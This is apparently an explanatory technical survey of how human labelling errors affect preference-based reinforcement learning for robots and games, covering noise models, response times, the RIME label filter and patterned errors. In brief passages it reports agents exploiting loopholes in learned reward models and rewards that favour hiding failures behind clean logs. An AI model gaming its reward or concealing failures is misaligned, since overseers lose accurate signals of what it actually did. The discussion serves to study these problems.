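An overall accuracy of 72% could come from errors on near-ties, which do little harm, or from errors that favour failed attempts with clean logs, which reward the agent for hiding its failures. A program that infers rewards from people's answers therefore has to assume which pairs people are likely to get wrong. Researchers also need a formula for these errors to make a synthetic labeller answer like a person.

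### Errors on close pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula already contains one kind of error, and a scale parameter β controls how common it is:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

When β is 1, this is the same formula as before. When β is 0, the evaluator picks at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the clip with the higher total. The table shows the chance of picking the worse clip.

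| Difference in total reward | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 45% | 27% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.7% | Practically 0 |

This describes someone whose impression of each clip is slightly blurred.

A program that learns the rewards from scratch can't also learn β, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such programs usually set β to 1, so the size of the learned rewards reflects how consistent the evaluator was. If two people have the same tastes but one is more erratic, the program will learn smaller rewards from the erratic person's comparisons.

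In a synthetic labeller the rewards are fixed, so the choice of β matters. But the same β can represent very different levels of human reliability. With β at 1, a labeller makes almost no errors when clips typically differ by 20 points, but is barely better than chance when they differ by 0.1.

### Slips on easy pairs

People also press the wrong key when the answer is obvious. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability to

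$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.05 + 0.9\,P$$

A random answer agrees with the intended one half the time, so making 10% of answers random has the same effect as reversing 5% of them. The predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip therefore stays between 5% and 95%, however different the clips are. Christiano and colleagues explained that a person's chance of error doesn't shrink to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme, but they gave no measurement to support the 10% figure.

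This small change has a large effect on training. Suppose the reward model puts one clip 10 points ahead and the evaluator picks the other. Under the plain formula, the loss is about 10, and training pulls the two totals together almost as hard as a single answer can. With the 5% floor, the loss is about 3 and the pull is over a thousand times weaker, so the answer has almost no effect. This is useful if the evaluator picked the wrong clip by accident, but harmful if the evaluator was right and the reward model had failed to capture something important.

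### Simulated people

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a public set of tests for preference-based reinforcement learning and a program that imitates several human failings. The program scores a clip of $H$ steps by

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

and puts the two scores into the formula with β. When γ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones. Two thresholds and a mistake rate ε complete the program, and each labeller in the table changes one of these settings.

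| Labeller | What it does | Setting | Human behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | None |
| Stochastic | Picks by the Bradley-Terry formula | β = 1 | Inconsistency on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Gives early steps less weight | γ = 0.9 | Remembering mainly the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | Reverses one answer in ten | ε = 0.1 | Accidental slips |
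| Skipping | Discards a pair if both totals are below a threshold | Skip threshold above 0 | Seeing nothing worth comparing |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Tie threshold above 0 | Finding the clips equally good |

The mistaken labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, which is twice the error rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and half of those answers would be right by chance.

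With γ = 0.9, the short-sighted labeller forgets very quickly. In a clip of thirty steps, which would last a second and a half in the robot-arm simulation, the first step keeps only 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, of its weight. In Vestergaard and Schultz's experiment with streams of coins, people's memory faded slowly enough that the start of such a clip would keep about 88%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.996. Judging coins is different from judging robots, but 0.9 seems far too low for clips this short. Christiano and colleagues used no discounting, which they described as modelling a person who doesn't care when things happen within a clip.

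All the failings can be combined. The program first discards the pair if neither total reaches the skip threshold, then records a tie if the totals are close enough. Otherwise it draws a preference from the formula and reverses it with probability ε. Suppose the clean grasp has a total of 3 and the fumbled one a total of 2, with thresholds of 1 for skipping and 0.5 for ties. The program neither skips the pair nor records a tie. With β and γ both at 1, it picks the clean grasp with probability 0.73, and a 10% mistake rate (ε = 0.1) lowers that to 0.68.

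Some details of this procedure differ from how real people judge clips. The checks for skipping and ties use the exact totals without γ, so even a labeller simulated as forgetting most of both clips can detect exactly whether they were equally good. The program also skips a pair when both clips are bad, whereas the people in *DAPPER* declined to judge pairs that looked alike. The skipping labeller would never skip two clips of excellent walking, even if they were impossible to tell apart.

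Lee and colleagues tested the errors one at a time to isolate their effects, and acknowledged that each "may not exactly model real human behavior".

### What random flips do to the learned reward

Suppose an evaluator would prefer the first clip with probability $p$, but reverses each answer by accident with probability $e$. The recorded answer is "first" if they meant it and didn't slip, or if they meant "second" and did:

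$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Suppose a person prefers one behaviour over another with probability $p = 0.9$, and each answer has a probability $e = 0.1$ of being flipped when recorded. The recorded share favouring that behaviour is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.82. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1, a preference probability $q$ implies a reward difference of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The true difference is 2.20, but a program that does not account for the flips will infer 1.52 from the recorded share.

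The order of the two clips survives. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so with enough answers, the majority will still favour the better clip. When $e$ is exactly one half, the answers contain no information, and above one half the order reverses.

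The flips don't shrink every difference by the same proportion, though.

| True preference | True difference | Recorded share with 10% flips | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

Small differences keep about 80% of their size, while the largest one here keeps less than half. This uneven shrinkage can change what an agent does even if every pair is still ranked correctly. Suppose people prefer a fast attempt to a slow one with probability 0.60, and a slow attempt to a crash with probability 0.99. Going fast is then worth the risk if the chance of a crash is below 0.41 / (0.41 + 4.60), or about 8%. With the inferred differences, the limit rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 2.11), or about 13%. The agent will therefore accept a higher risk of crashing than people want, because random slips make a crash look less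 bad than it is.

If the flip rate is known, a program can avoid this by fitting $p'$ instead of $p$. The adjustment by Christiano and colleagues does so for a flip rate of 5%.

### Errors that more labels can't fix

Suppose an evaluator never notices collisions and judges the robot arm only by its speed. The fast attempt earns 2 points for speed and loses 4 for hitting a can, while the slow attempt earns 1 point for speed and hits nothing. The true totals are −2 and 1, so someone who noticed the collision would prefer the slow attempt with probability 0.95. This evaluator compares 2 with 1 and prefers the fast attempt with probability 0.73.

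The order has reversed, which random flips with a probability below one half can't do. As with the misleading installation log, more answers would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The reward model would learn no penalty for collisions. If fast attempts also collide more often than slow ones, it might even learn to reward collisions.

A low overall error rate can hide the problem. If a collision like this decides one pair in ten, and the evaluator makes no errors on the rest, only about 7% of their answers are wrong. Random errors at that rate would leave every pair in the right order, but these errors reverse the order of the pairs decided by a collision, which are the pairs that show why collisions matter.

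Other evaluators can correct the error if enough of them notice the collisions. In this example, the slow attempt would still win a majority of answers as long as fewer than about two thirds of evaluators missed them. But if the camera angle hides the collision from everyone, a larger crowd is no better than one person. (Evaluators who judge by regret also depart from the reward totals systematically, but they are applying another standard and haven't overlooked anything.)

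Careful evaluators can give different labels to nearly identical clips. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes two driving clips that are almost identical, except that in one of them the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A person will prefer the safe version to a clip of crooked but careful driving, and will prefer the crooked driving to the version that endangers the pedestrian. A program that expects similar clips to get similar labels could treat the odd label as noise and smooth it away, discarding the information about the pedestrian. Without looking at the clips, it is hard to distinguish a careless answer from one based on a detail that lasted a fraction of a second.

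### Using the time an answer takes

None of the formulas so far use the time people take to answer. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, the choice and the time come from the same process. The evaluator accumulates evidence moment by moment. On average it moves towards the better clip at a rate $v$, which equals the reward difference, but it also jitters at random. The evaluator picks the first clip when the running total reaches $+a$, and the second when it reaches $-a$. Then

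$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. If $v$ is zero, the mean time is $a^2$. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to $2a$, so β measures how much evidence the person demands before answering. The table sets $a$ to 1 and gives times in arbitrary units.

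| Reward difference $v$ | Chance of picking the better clip | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

People almost always pick the better clip in both of the last two rows, so it would take many answers to distinguish the rows by choices alone, but the decision time halves from one to the next. If caution, $a$, doubles, a person facing a difference of 0.5 is right 88% of the time instead of 73%, but takes more than three times as long.

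A program can recover the reward difference by coding the choices as +1 and −1, then dividing their average by the average decision time, which gives $v/a$. The recovered difference is large when answers are quick and unanimous, and small when they are slow or divided.

Response times can also help when evaluators disagree. Suppose 40% of people prefer A to B with a difference of 4, and 60% prefer B to A with a difference of 1. The average difference is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1, or 1 point in favour of A. Yet with $a$ at 1, B would win about 53% of the choices, and a reward model fitted to those choices would rank B higher. The people who favour A would answer about three times as fast, which shows that their preference is stronger. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and times are enough to recover the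 average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The proof requires everyone to be equally cautious. If the people who favour B are merely more careful, their slower answers will look like weaker preferences.

### Do response times improve learning?

In simulations, response times clearly help a program learn rewards from people's choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) showed in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that a program's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when it uses only choices, but not when it also uses response times. Their tests included a large collection of AI-generated images, but a program produced both the choices and the times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assumed less about the decision process in *ResponseRank*. Their method sorts each person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward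 model to put the differences in reward in the same order, which avoids comparing a quick person with a slow one. With simulated times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. Adding response times reduced errors in identifying each person's favourite option, mainly because of pairs where the person strongly preferred one option. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which real people may not.

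The best evidence from real answers comes from Echenique and colleagues, who used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately and used the average as the target. From 5,000 anonymous answers, the method that used response times came within about 4 degrees of the target's direction, while the method that used only choices was off by 6 or 7 degrees. Both were close, so the improvement was real but small. The evidence that response times helped is more convincing because the target was estimated from choices alone.

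Kaufmann and colleagues found no such benefit in MultiPref, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers that includes response times. They suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and justify their choice. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was a better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Their experiments with simulated robots and driving used differences in the hidden reward as the signal, so they provide no evidence about human response times.

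Nobody seems to have trained a robot on human comparisons of trajectories together with real response times. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people made two-option judgements about manipulation tasks, and answered faster when the evidence was more one-sided according to a computer model (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in two experiments). This suggests that the basic pattern extends beyond decisions about money, although the judgements weren't preferences about an agent's behaviour. White and colleagues' participants also took longest to compare clips of the Cheetah, where many pairs looked alike.

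Response times are harder to model for video because people spend much of that time watching. The drift-diffusion model allows for a fixed delay before the decision starts, but clips differ in length, and someone who sees a robot fall in the first second may stop watching. People also replay clips or get distracted. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that crowdworkers' response times may be unreliable because their attention varies. Researchers may not need new experiments to test all this. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that they can recover response times from time stamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to study them.

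### Which error models have researchers checked on people?

Human trajectory labels give the most support to the idea that errors concentrate on close pairs. In *DAPPER*, people judged more accurately when two behaviours differed more, and in the delivery game, the Bradley-Terry formula predicted people's choices better than guessing did. Neither result shows that errors decline exactly as the formula describes.

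The evidence for a constant rate of slips is mixed. Accuracy in *DAPPER* reached 100% on the most different pairs, whereas a 5% flip rate would limit it to about 95%. With only fifty easy pairs, though, that rate would still have an 8% chance of producing no slips. Adding a constant error rate didn't improve Knox and colleagues' predictions, but they had already dropped 35 people for preferring a segment in which the vehicle hit a sheep. Those 35 people are probably the best evidence that people slip on obvious pairs, because the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1 would predict almost no such answers with fifty dollars at stake. Some of them may have misunderstood the game, however.

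Ties and skipped pairs do occur, but the thresholds in the simulated labellers are conventions, as are the γ of 0.9 and the mistake rate of 10%. These conventions are still in use. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, tested their method on up to 100 scripted users, with perfect answers and with what they call "B-Pref noise". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also added artificial "human noise" to their labels. They describe human labels as inherently noisy, but the 2021 paper they cite for this is apparently the one by Lee and colleagues, in which a program generated the noise.

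The walker study by Metcalf and colleagues collected fifty answers per pair, so its data could replace some of these conventions with measurements. Plotting the share of people who chose the higher-reward clip against the difference in reward would show how quickly errors decline as the difference grows and whether they level off above zero. If most people chose the lower-reward clip in pairs with a large difference, that would suggest systematic errors.

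## How much label noise can learning tolerate, and can algorithms correct it?

With unlimited labels, a program could rank every pair correctly even if random errors reversed nearly half the labels. Real projects have only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so only experiments can show how much noise they can tolerate.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on nine Atari games in 2018. Each agent began by imitating an expert player, then learned from 6,800 labels produced by a synthetic labeller, whose error rate the researchers controlled. Their human contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs. Errors at those rates made little difference in most games but severely reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The expert recordings may have protected the other agents, so an agent that learns without them could be more sensitive to labelling errors.

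Human labels also led to clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout and Pong, where random mistakes can't explain much of the gap. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward learned from their labels sometimes favoured dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labels contained random mistakes, and the contractors' dislike of deaths also made the agent passive.

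### Why some tasks are more sensitive

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so in most pairs neither clip contains any. The synthetic labeller records these pairs as ties, which don't show which events earn points.

If one clip in a hundred contained points, only about 135 of 6,800 random pairs would have points in exactly one clip. With a 10% error rate, about 13 of those labels would be backwards. A person who also picked a winner by accident on 10% of the pairs where neither clip had points would add about 670 false preferences, over five times the number of correct labels on scoring pairs. These false preferences are random, so they would cancel out in a large enough dataset, but a neural network can memorise them in a small one. In a game where almost every pair differs in points, the same error rate would leave about 6,100 correct labels and 680 wrong ones.

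In Enduro, at the other extreme, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the synthetic labeller often prefers one clip to another because of a single point. The reward model failed to learn many of these preferences, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent still played well because the model had learned that crashes are bad. Wrong labels on near-identical clips would presumably have done little harm.

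Label noise can also create loopholes in the reward model that agents exploit. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the predicted reward rise while the game score fell, especially when labels were noisy. The drop was temporary, because new labels on the latest behaviour corrected the reward model. When they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes and did much worse. Projects that collect all their labels in advance can't correct the reward model this way.

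### Which simulated errors do the most harm?

Lee and colleagues tried their simulated labellers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They compared two learning algorithms, and PEBBLE did better in most tasks. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before any labelling begins and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the labellers that never gave a wrong answer, including those that skipped pairs or declared near-ties. They often did poorly when the labeller reversed one answer in ten or chose by the Bradley-Terry formula.

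Lee and colleagues published their scores only as graphs, but *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE with most of the same labellers. The walking scores below are out of 1,000, and the Button Press column shows how often a robot arm successfully pressed a button.

| Labeller | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% |
| Declares near-ties | 931 | 743 | 100% |
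| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% |
| Reverses one in ten | 749 | – | 93% |

On the Quadruped, a four-legged robot, the labellers that declared ties or skipped pairs gave better results than the perfect labeller. Scores varied a lot between runs, but Lee and colleagues independently found the same thing. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that human labels did so well early in the walker study because people declared ties. The synthetic labeller called a tie when two clips differed by less than 10% of what the current agent would typically earn in a clip, so as the agent improved, the labeller needed a larger difference to prefer one clip.

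Label smoothing, a simple remedy, did little for the labeller that reversed one answer in ten. It replaces a label of (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05), so that the reward model is never trained towards complete certainty. Lee and colleagues describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the two adjustments work differently. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, Christiano and colleagues' 5% floor removes almost all of the label's influence, while smoothing keeps about 95% of it. Cheng and colleagues also found smoothing almost useless when 30% of labels were wrong.

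### How RIME filters labels

Cheng and colleagues built RIME on PEBBLE. Their method relies on the common finding that neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. A label that clashes badly with what the reward model has learned from the others is therefore more likely to be wrong.

The clash is the loss on that label. For a left-or-right answer, this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gave the evaluator's answer. Every time the reward model trains, RIME sorts all the labels collected so far by their loss. The table uses thresholds of 2.85 and 6.9.

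| Probability the model gave to the evaluator's answer | Loss | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.31 | Trains on the label |
| 0.27 | 1.31 | Trains on the label |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | Leaves it out for now |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reverses it and trains on the reversed label |

Mild disagreement is allowed, and a label that RIME leaves out can return later if the model changes. Cheng and colleagues fixed the upper threshold at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only if the model gave the evaluator's answer less than one chance in a thousand. The lower threshold changes during training:

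$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The weight $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the β in the Bradley-Terry formula) falls from 3 to 1.

The first two terms come from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and each wrong answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A reversed label must therefore have a loss of at least

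$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and reversed labels have losses of at least 2.35, so a threshold of 2.35 separates them. The third term raises the threshold because correct labels about unfamiliar behaviour can also have large losses. With $s$ at 0.5, the threshold would start at 3.85 and end at 2.85.

The separation is perfect only if the model already fits every correct label. The two ranges can overlap once $\rho$ exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), which means the model assigns a probability below 0.5 to at least one supposedly correct answer. This is normal early in training, when the model has seen few labels, and a bad early decision about which labels to keep can distort all later decisions.

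RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. While PEBBLE's agent explores, it earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, and RIME trains the reward model to predict that bonus. The model then starts the labelling phase with some information about the agent's movements instead of random weights. The warm start also makes the switch from the bonus to the learned reward less abrupt. Cheng and colleagues found that when labelling began, PEBBLE's agents lost much of what they had learned from exploring, especially if the labels were noisy.

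### How much the filter helps

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks, randomly reversing labels at five rates of up to 30%. The table shows the average of ten runs at each rate.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 42% |

The gains are large on every task except Cheetah, but these experiments used at least twice as many labels when the error rate was 20% or higher. When Cheng and colleagues held the number of labels constant, RIME's success rate in Button Press was 99.9% with 10% errors, 92% with 20% and 39% with 30%. Its Walker scores were 909, 806 and 493. Doubling the labels at the 30% error rate raised the results to 80% in Button Press and 741 in Walker. Filtering therefore gets better results from noisy labels, but more labels are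 still needed as the error rate rises.

Both parts of RIME mattered on the Walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% errors. PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised that to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. In Button Press, which had 20,000 labels, the filter worked fairly well on its own, raising success from 22% to 65%. A much simpler method, which drops up to 30% of the labels with the largest losses, did nearly as well as the full RIME in Button Press (74% against 80%) and on the Quadruped. However, it had an unfair advantage because its limit matched the true error rate, which nobody would know in a real project.

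In one small test with people, five students with no background in robotics taught the Hopper to do backflips. They were told only the goal and gave 100 comparisons for each method. They judged clips from RIME and PEBBLE in a shuffled order, without knowing which method produced each clip. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. The RIME agent still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE.

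Random errors are very unlikely to explain this 40% mismatch. If each answer had a 40% chance of being backwards, it would carry at most 0.03 bits of information, so 100 answers would carry about 3 bits, which seems too little to specify a backflip. If the students were always right on 20 clear pairs and guessed on the other 80, the mismatch would also be 40%, but the clear pairs alone could carry up to 20 bits. The students may also have had a sensible idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula. Either way, the result is encouraging for novice evaluators but is little evidence of how much random noise learning can tolerate.

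### Adding clips that nobody has labelled

Another approach is to use the reward model to label more pairs. Kang and colleagues train a reward model on the labelled pairs and use it to label ten to a hundred times as many unlabelled ones. They then train a second model on both sets and repeat. Many such methods also penalise the model if a tiny change to a clip changes its output. This penalty helped with walking robots but did badly on arm tasks such as opening a window. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results to pairs like the two driving clips that differed only in the treatment of a pedestrian.

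STRAPPER adds a term that penalises the model for fitting labels borrowed from unrelated pairs, which pushes it towards confident answers. It matched or beat the alternatives on arm tasks but lowered performance on walking tasks. The noise test used only the Walker, with three runs per setting. STRAPPER held up better than PEBBLE there as the labels got noisier, but this is weak evidence for noise correction in general.

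Training on a model's own labels can also make results worse, because if the first model has learned from bad labels, it will copy their errors onto thousands of new pairs. SURF, an earlier method that trains this way, averaged 211 on the Walker in Cheng and colleagues' noise tests, far below PEBBLE's 692.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Nearly all these tests reverse labels at random, but Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the errors depend on the behaviour in the clips. They started with perfect answers from a synthetic labeller and reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of them according to one of these rules.

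| Type of error | Which labels the program reverses |
|---|---|
| Distance | Those on the clips with the most similar states and actions |
| Compressed distance | The same, after a neural network has summarised each clip |
| Magnitude | Mainly those on clips that differ greatly in the torques at the joints |
| Uncertainty | Those on pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal totals |
| Three hybrids | Those that score high on uncertainty combined with one of the first three rules |
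| Adversarial | Those whose reversed version clashes least with the reward model |

The adversarial rule targets RIME. No real evaluator could follow it, because it requires knowing both the correct answer and the model's prediction. The other rules imitate mistakes people might make, such as confusing two clips that look alike.

Li and colleagues ran RIME five times in each condition, using 1,000 labels for the Walker and the Cheetah and 4,000 for the Quadruped. They also ran PEBBLE, which has no step for removing noise, in every condition except those with adversarial errors. The table shows final scores with 30% of labels reversed.

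| Errors | Walker: RIME | Walker: PEBBLE | Cheetah: RIME | Cheetah: PEBBLE | Quadruped: RIME | Quadruped: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 535 | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Distance | 517 | 361 | 381 | 399 | 214 | 136 |
| Compressed distance | 663 | 196 | 369 | 490 | 230 | 185 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 209 | 440 | 307 | 216 | 127 |
| Uncertainty | 498 | 280 | 182 | 322 | 195 | 146 |
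| Distance and uncertainty | 369 | 391 | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |
| Compressed distance and uncertainty | 267 | 428 | 433 | 440 | 150 | 102 |
| Magnitude and uncertainty | 338 | 216 | 403 | 356 | 130 | 149 |

RIME deteriorated most on the Cheetah. At a 40% error rate, it scored 309 when the errors were random, 2 when they depended on uncertainty, and almost 0 when they depended on both distance and uncertainty. Across all four error rates and all eight types of patterned error, RIME scored lower with patterned errors than with random ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on the Cheetah, 24 on the Quadruped, and only 11 on the Walker.

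Li and colleagues found similar results overall in three robot-arm tasks, where patterned errors were worse about four times in five. Errors on similar clips were surprisingly harmful in Hammer, where a rate of only 10% cut the average reward from 4,058 to 1,378. Confusing two similar clips of a walking robot does little harm, because they usually deserve similar rewards, but two similar clips of a hammer may differ in whether it hits the nail. The same property of arm tasks troubled Kang and colleagues.

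The counts make the evidence look firmer than it is. In each condition, Li and colleagues compared all eight types with the same five runs of random errors, so if those runs happened to score unusually well, all eight would look harmful. They also tried several mixtures of magnitude and uncertainty and chose one separately for each task and error rate. Their results for random errors also differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. With 1,000 labels and 30% errors on the Walker, RIME scored 741 in one paper and 363 in the other, a larger gap than most of the differences between types of error.

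### Did the method without a filter do better?

Li and colleagues write that methods without noise removal can beat RIME in a majority of settings, but that depends on the comparison. They also ran SURF and a fourth method, RUNE, and say that RIME was not consistently the best of the four in 94% of cases on the Cheetah, 63% on the Walker and 56% on the Quadruped. In their published final scores, which include random errors, RIME came first in 6 of 32 cases on the Cheetah, 16 of 32 on the Walker and 23 of 32 on the Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first in about 8 of 32 cases.

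Against PEBBLE alone, RIME scored higher in 54 of 84 comparisons with patterned errors. On the Cheetah, one of the three robots, PEBBLE scored higher without the filter in 18 of 28. The filter therefore helped more often than it hurt, but not consistently.

### Why patterned errors get past a filter

RIME's filter detects labels with a high loss, which are those the model considered unlikely. A random error usually has a high loss because most labels on similar pairs contradict it. Suppose evaluators compare a gentle attempt with one that hits a can in a hundred similar pairs, and wrongly prefer the collision in ten. The model learns to predict a probability of about 0.9 that the gentle attempt is preferred. Each wrong label then has a loss of 2.3 and each correct one 0.1, so the wrong labels are easy to find.

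Suppose most evaluators don't notice collisions, and in ninety of a hundred pairs they pick the faster attempt even though it includes a collision. The model learns to prefer the collision, so it assigns a low probability to the ten correct labels. A filter that targets unlikely labels would discard those ten, or reverse them if the model became confident enough, which would make the learned reward worse even though the data became more consistent.

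Errors also get through on pairs where the reward model is uncertain. If it predicts equal totals, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the evaluator chose. A threshold of 2.85 would let every such label through. Training on the wrong labels then moves the model's predictions for similar pairs in the wrong direction.

This explanation doesn't account for magnitude errors, which also follow a pattern but were often easier for RIME to handle than random errors, especially in the arm tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can detect that the suspicious labels all involve large torques. Their formula may also help, because it makes a reversal likely when the clip with larger torques comes first and unlikely when it comes second. Similar pairs would then get conflicting labels, which the filter relies on. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

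Li and colleagues used no human labels, so their results don't show whether people make errors like these. Some of their scripted labellers are a harsher test than any plausible evaluator would be. Under the uncertainty rule, the labeller gets all the most uncertain pairs wrong, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess right half the time.

Li and colleagues collected answers from vision-language models, AI models that interpret images. The smallest model compared pictures of a pole balancing on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time, mostly when the pictures were similar. An agent trained on its answers still scored −201, whereas random errors at the same rate gave −2,237 (0 would be perfect). A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 with random errors, though that comparison used a single run. These are machine judgements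 of still pictures, but they show that the error rate alone can be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn.

### When evaluators want different things

All these methods assume that each pair has one correct label. If one person prefers a fast robot and another a gentle one, their labels conflict even when neither makes a mistake, and a filter that removes one of the labels as an error discards a real preference.

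The usual way to combine several people's answers is a majority vote, which reduces random errors. If three people judge each pair and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But 6,000 answers then cover only 2,000 pairs, which carry at most about 1,040 bits of information, while 6,000 separate pairs with 20% errors would carry up to 1,670. In theory, an algorithm that can handle the noise should therefore learn more from new pairs than from majority votes.

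When people disagree because their preferences differ, majority voting is worse than fitting one reward to all the individual answers. If 60% of people prefer the fast robot and 40% the gentle one, voting labels every pair "fast", as if everyone agreed. Fitting to all the answers keeps the 60–40 split and learns a weaker preference for speed, but the resulting robot will still be fast.

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, groups people with similar preferences and learns one reward for each group. It first trains a shared neural network to predict how the robot's state will change from one step to the next. This stage uses no labels, so label noise can't affect it. PREC then assigns each person to the group whose reward best explains their answers, retrains each group's reward on its members' labels, and repeats both steps. People outside a group keep a small influence on its reward, which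 stops the reward for a group of two or three people from fitting their mistakes. Whoever deploys the robot chooses the number of groups, because each group's policy has to be tested for safety.

The experiments used 30 simulated users and four simulated robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, direction and speed, and labelled 50 or 100 individual clips good or bad. Kim and colleagues measured how well each user's assigned policy matched that user's weights. With users in three or five groups, PREC did better than either a single reward for everyone or a separate reward for each person, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. This is because a single reward averages over conflicting preferences, and each user provides too few labels to learn a separate reward well. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or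 28% of the labels.

With grouping, users' satisfaction on the Ant averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was only 0.17 for the least satisfied 30%. The experiments can't show how grouping compares with a majority vote, because the users judged different clips.

They also don't show that real evaluators fall into such groups. Kim and Choi's tests in *To Go Far, Go Together* used scripted users as well. The crowd labels that Zhou and Biyik couldn't fit with a single reward would be a good test of the method, provided that the data record who gave each answer. Separate rewards should predict answers not used for fitting better than a single reward does if the workers wanted different things, but grouping the workers should make little difference if they were merely careless.

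Grouping evaluators also doesn't distinguish a shared preference from a shared failure to notice something. Evaluators who never notice collisions answer consistently and agree with each other, so PREC could put them in their own group and train a robot for them that is fast but knocks over cans. Someone would have to point out the collisions and ask them again to find out whether they want that robot.
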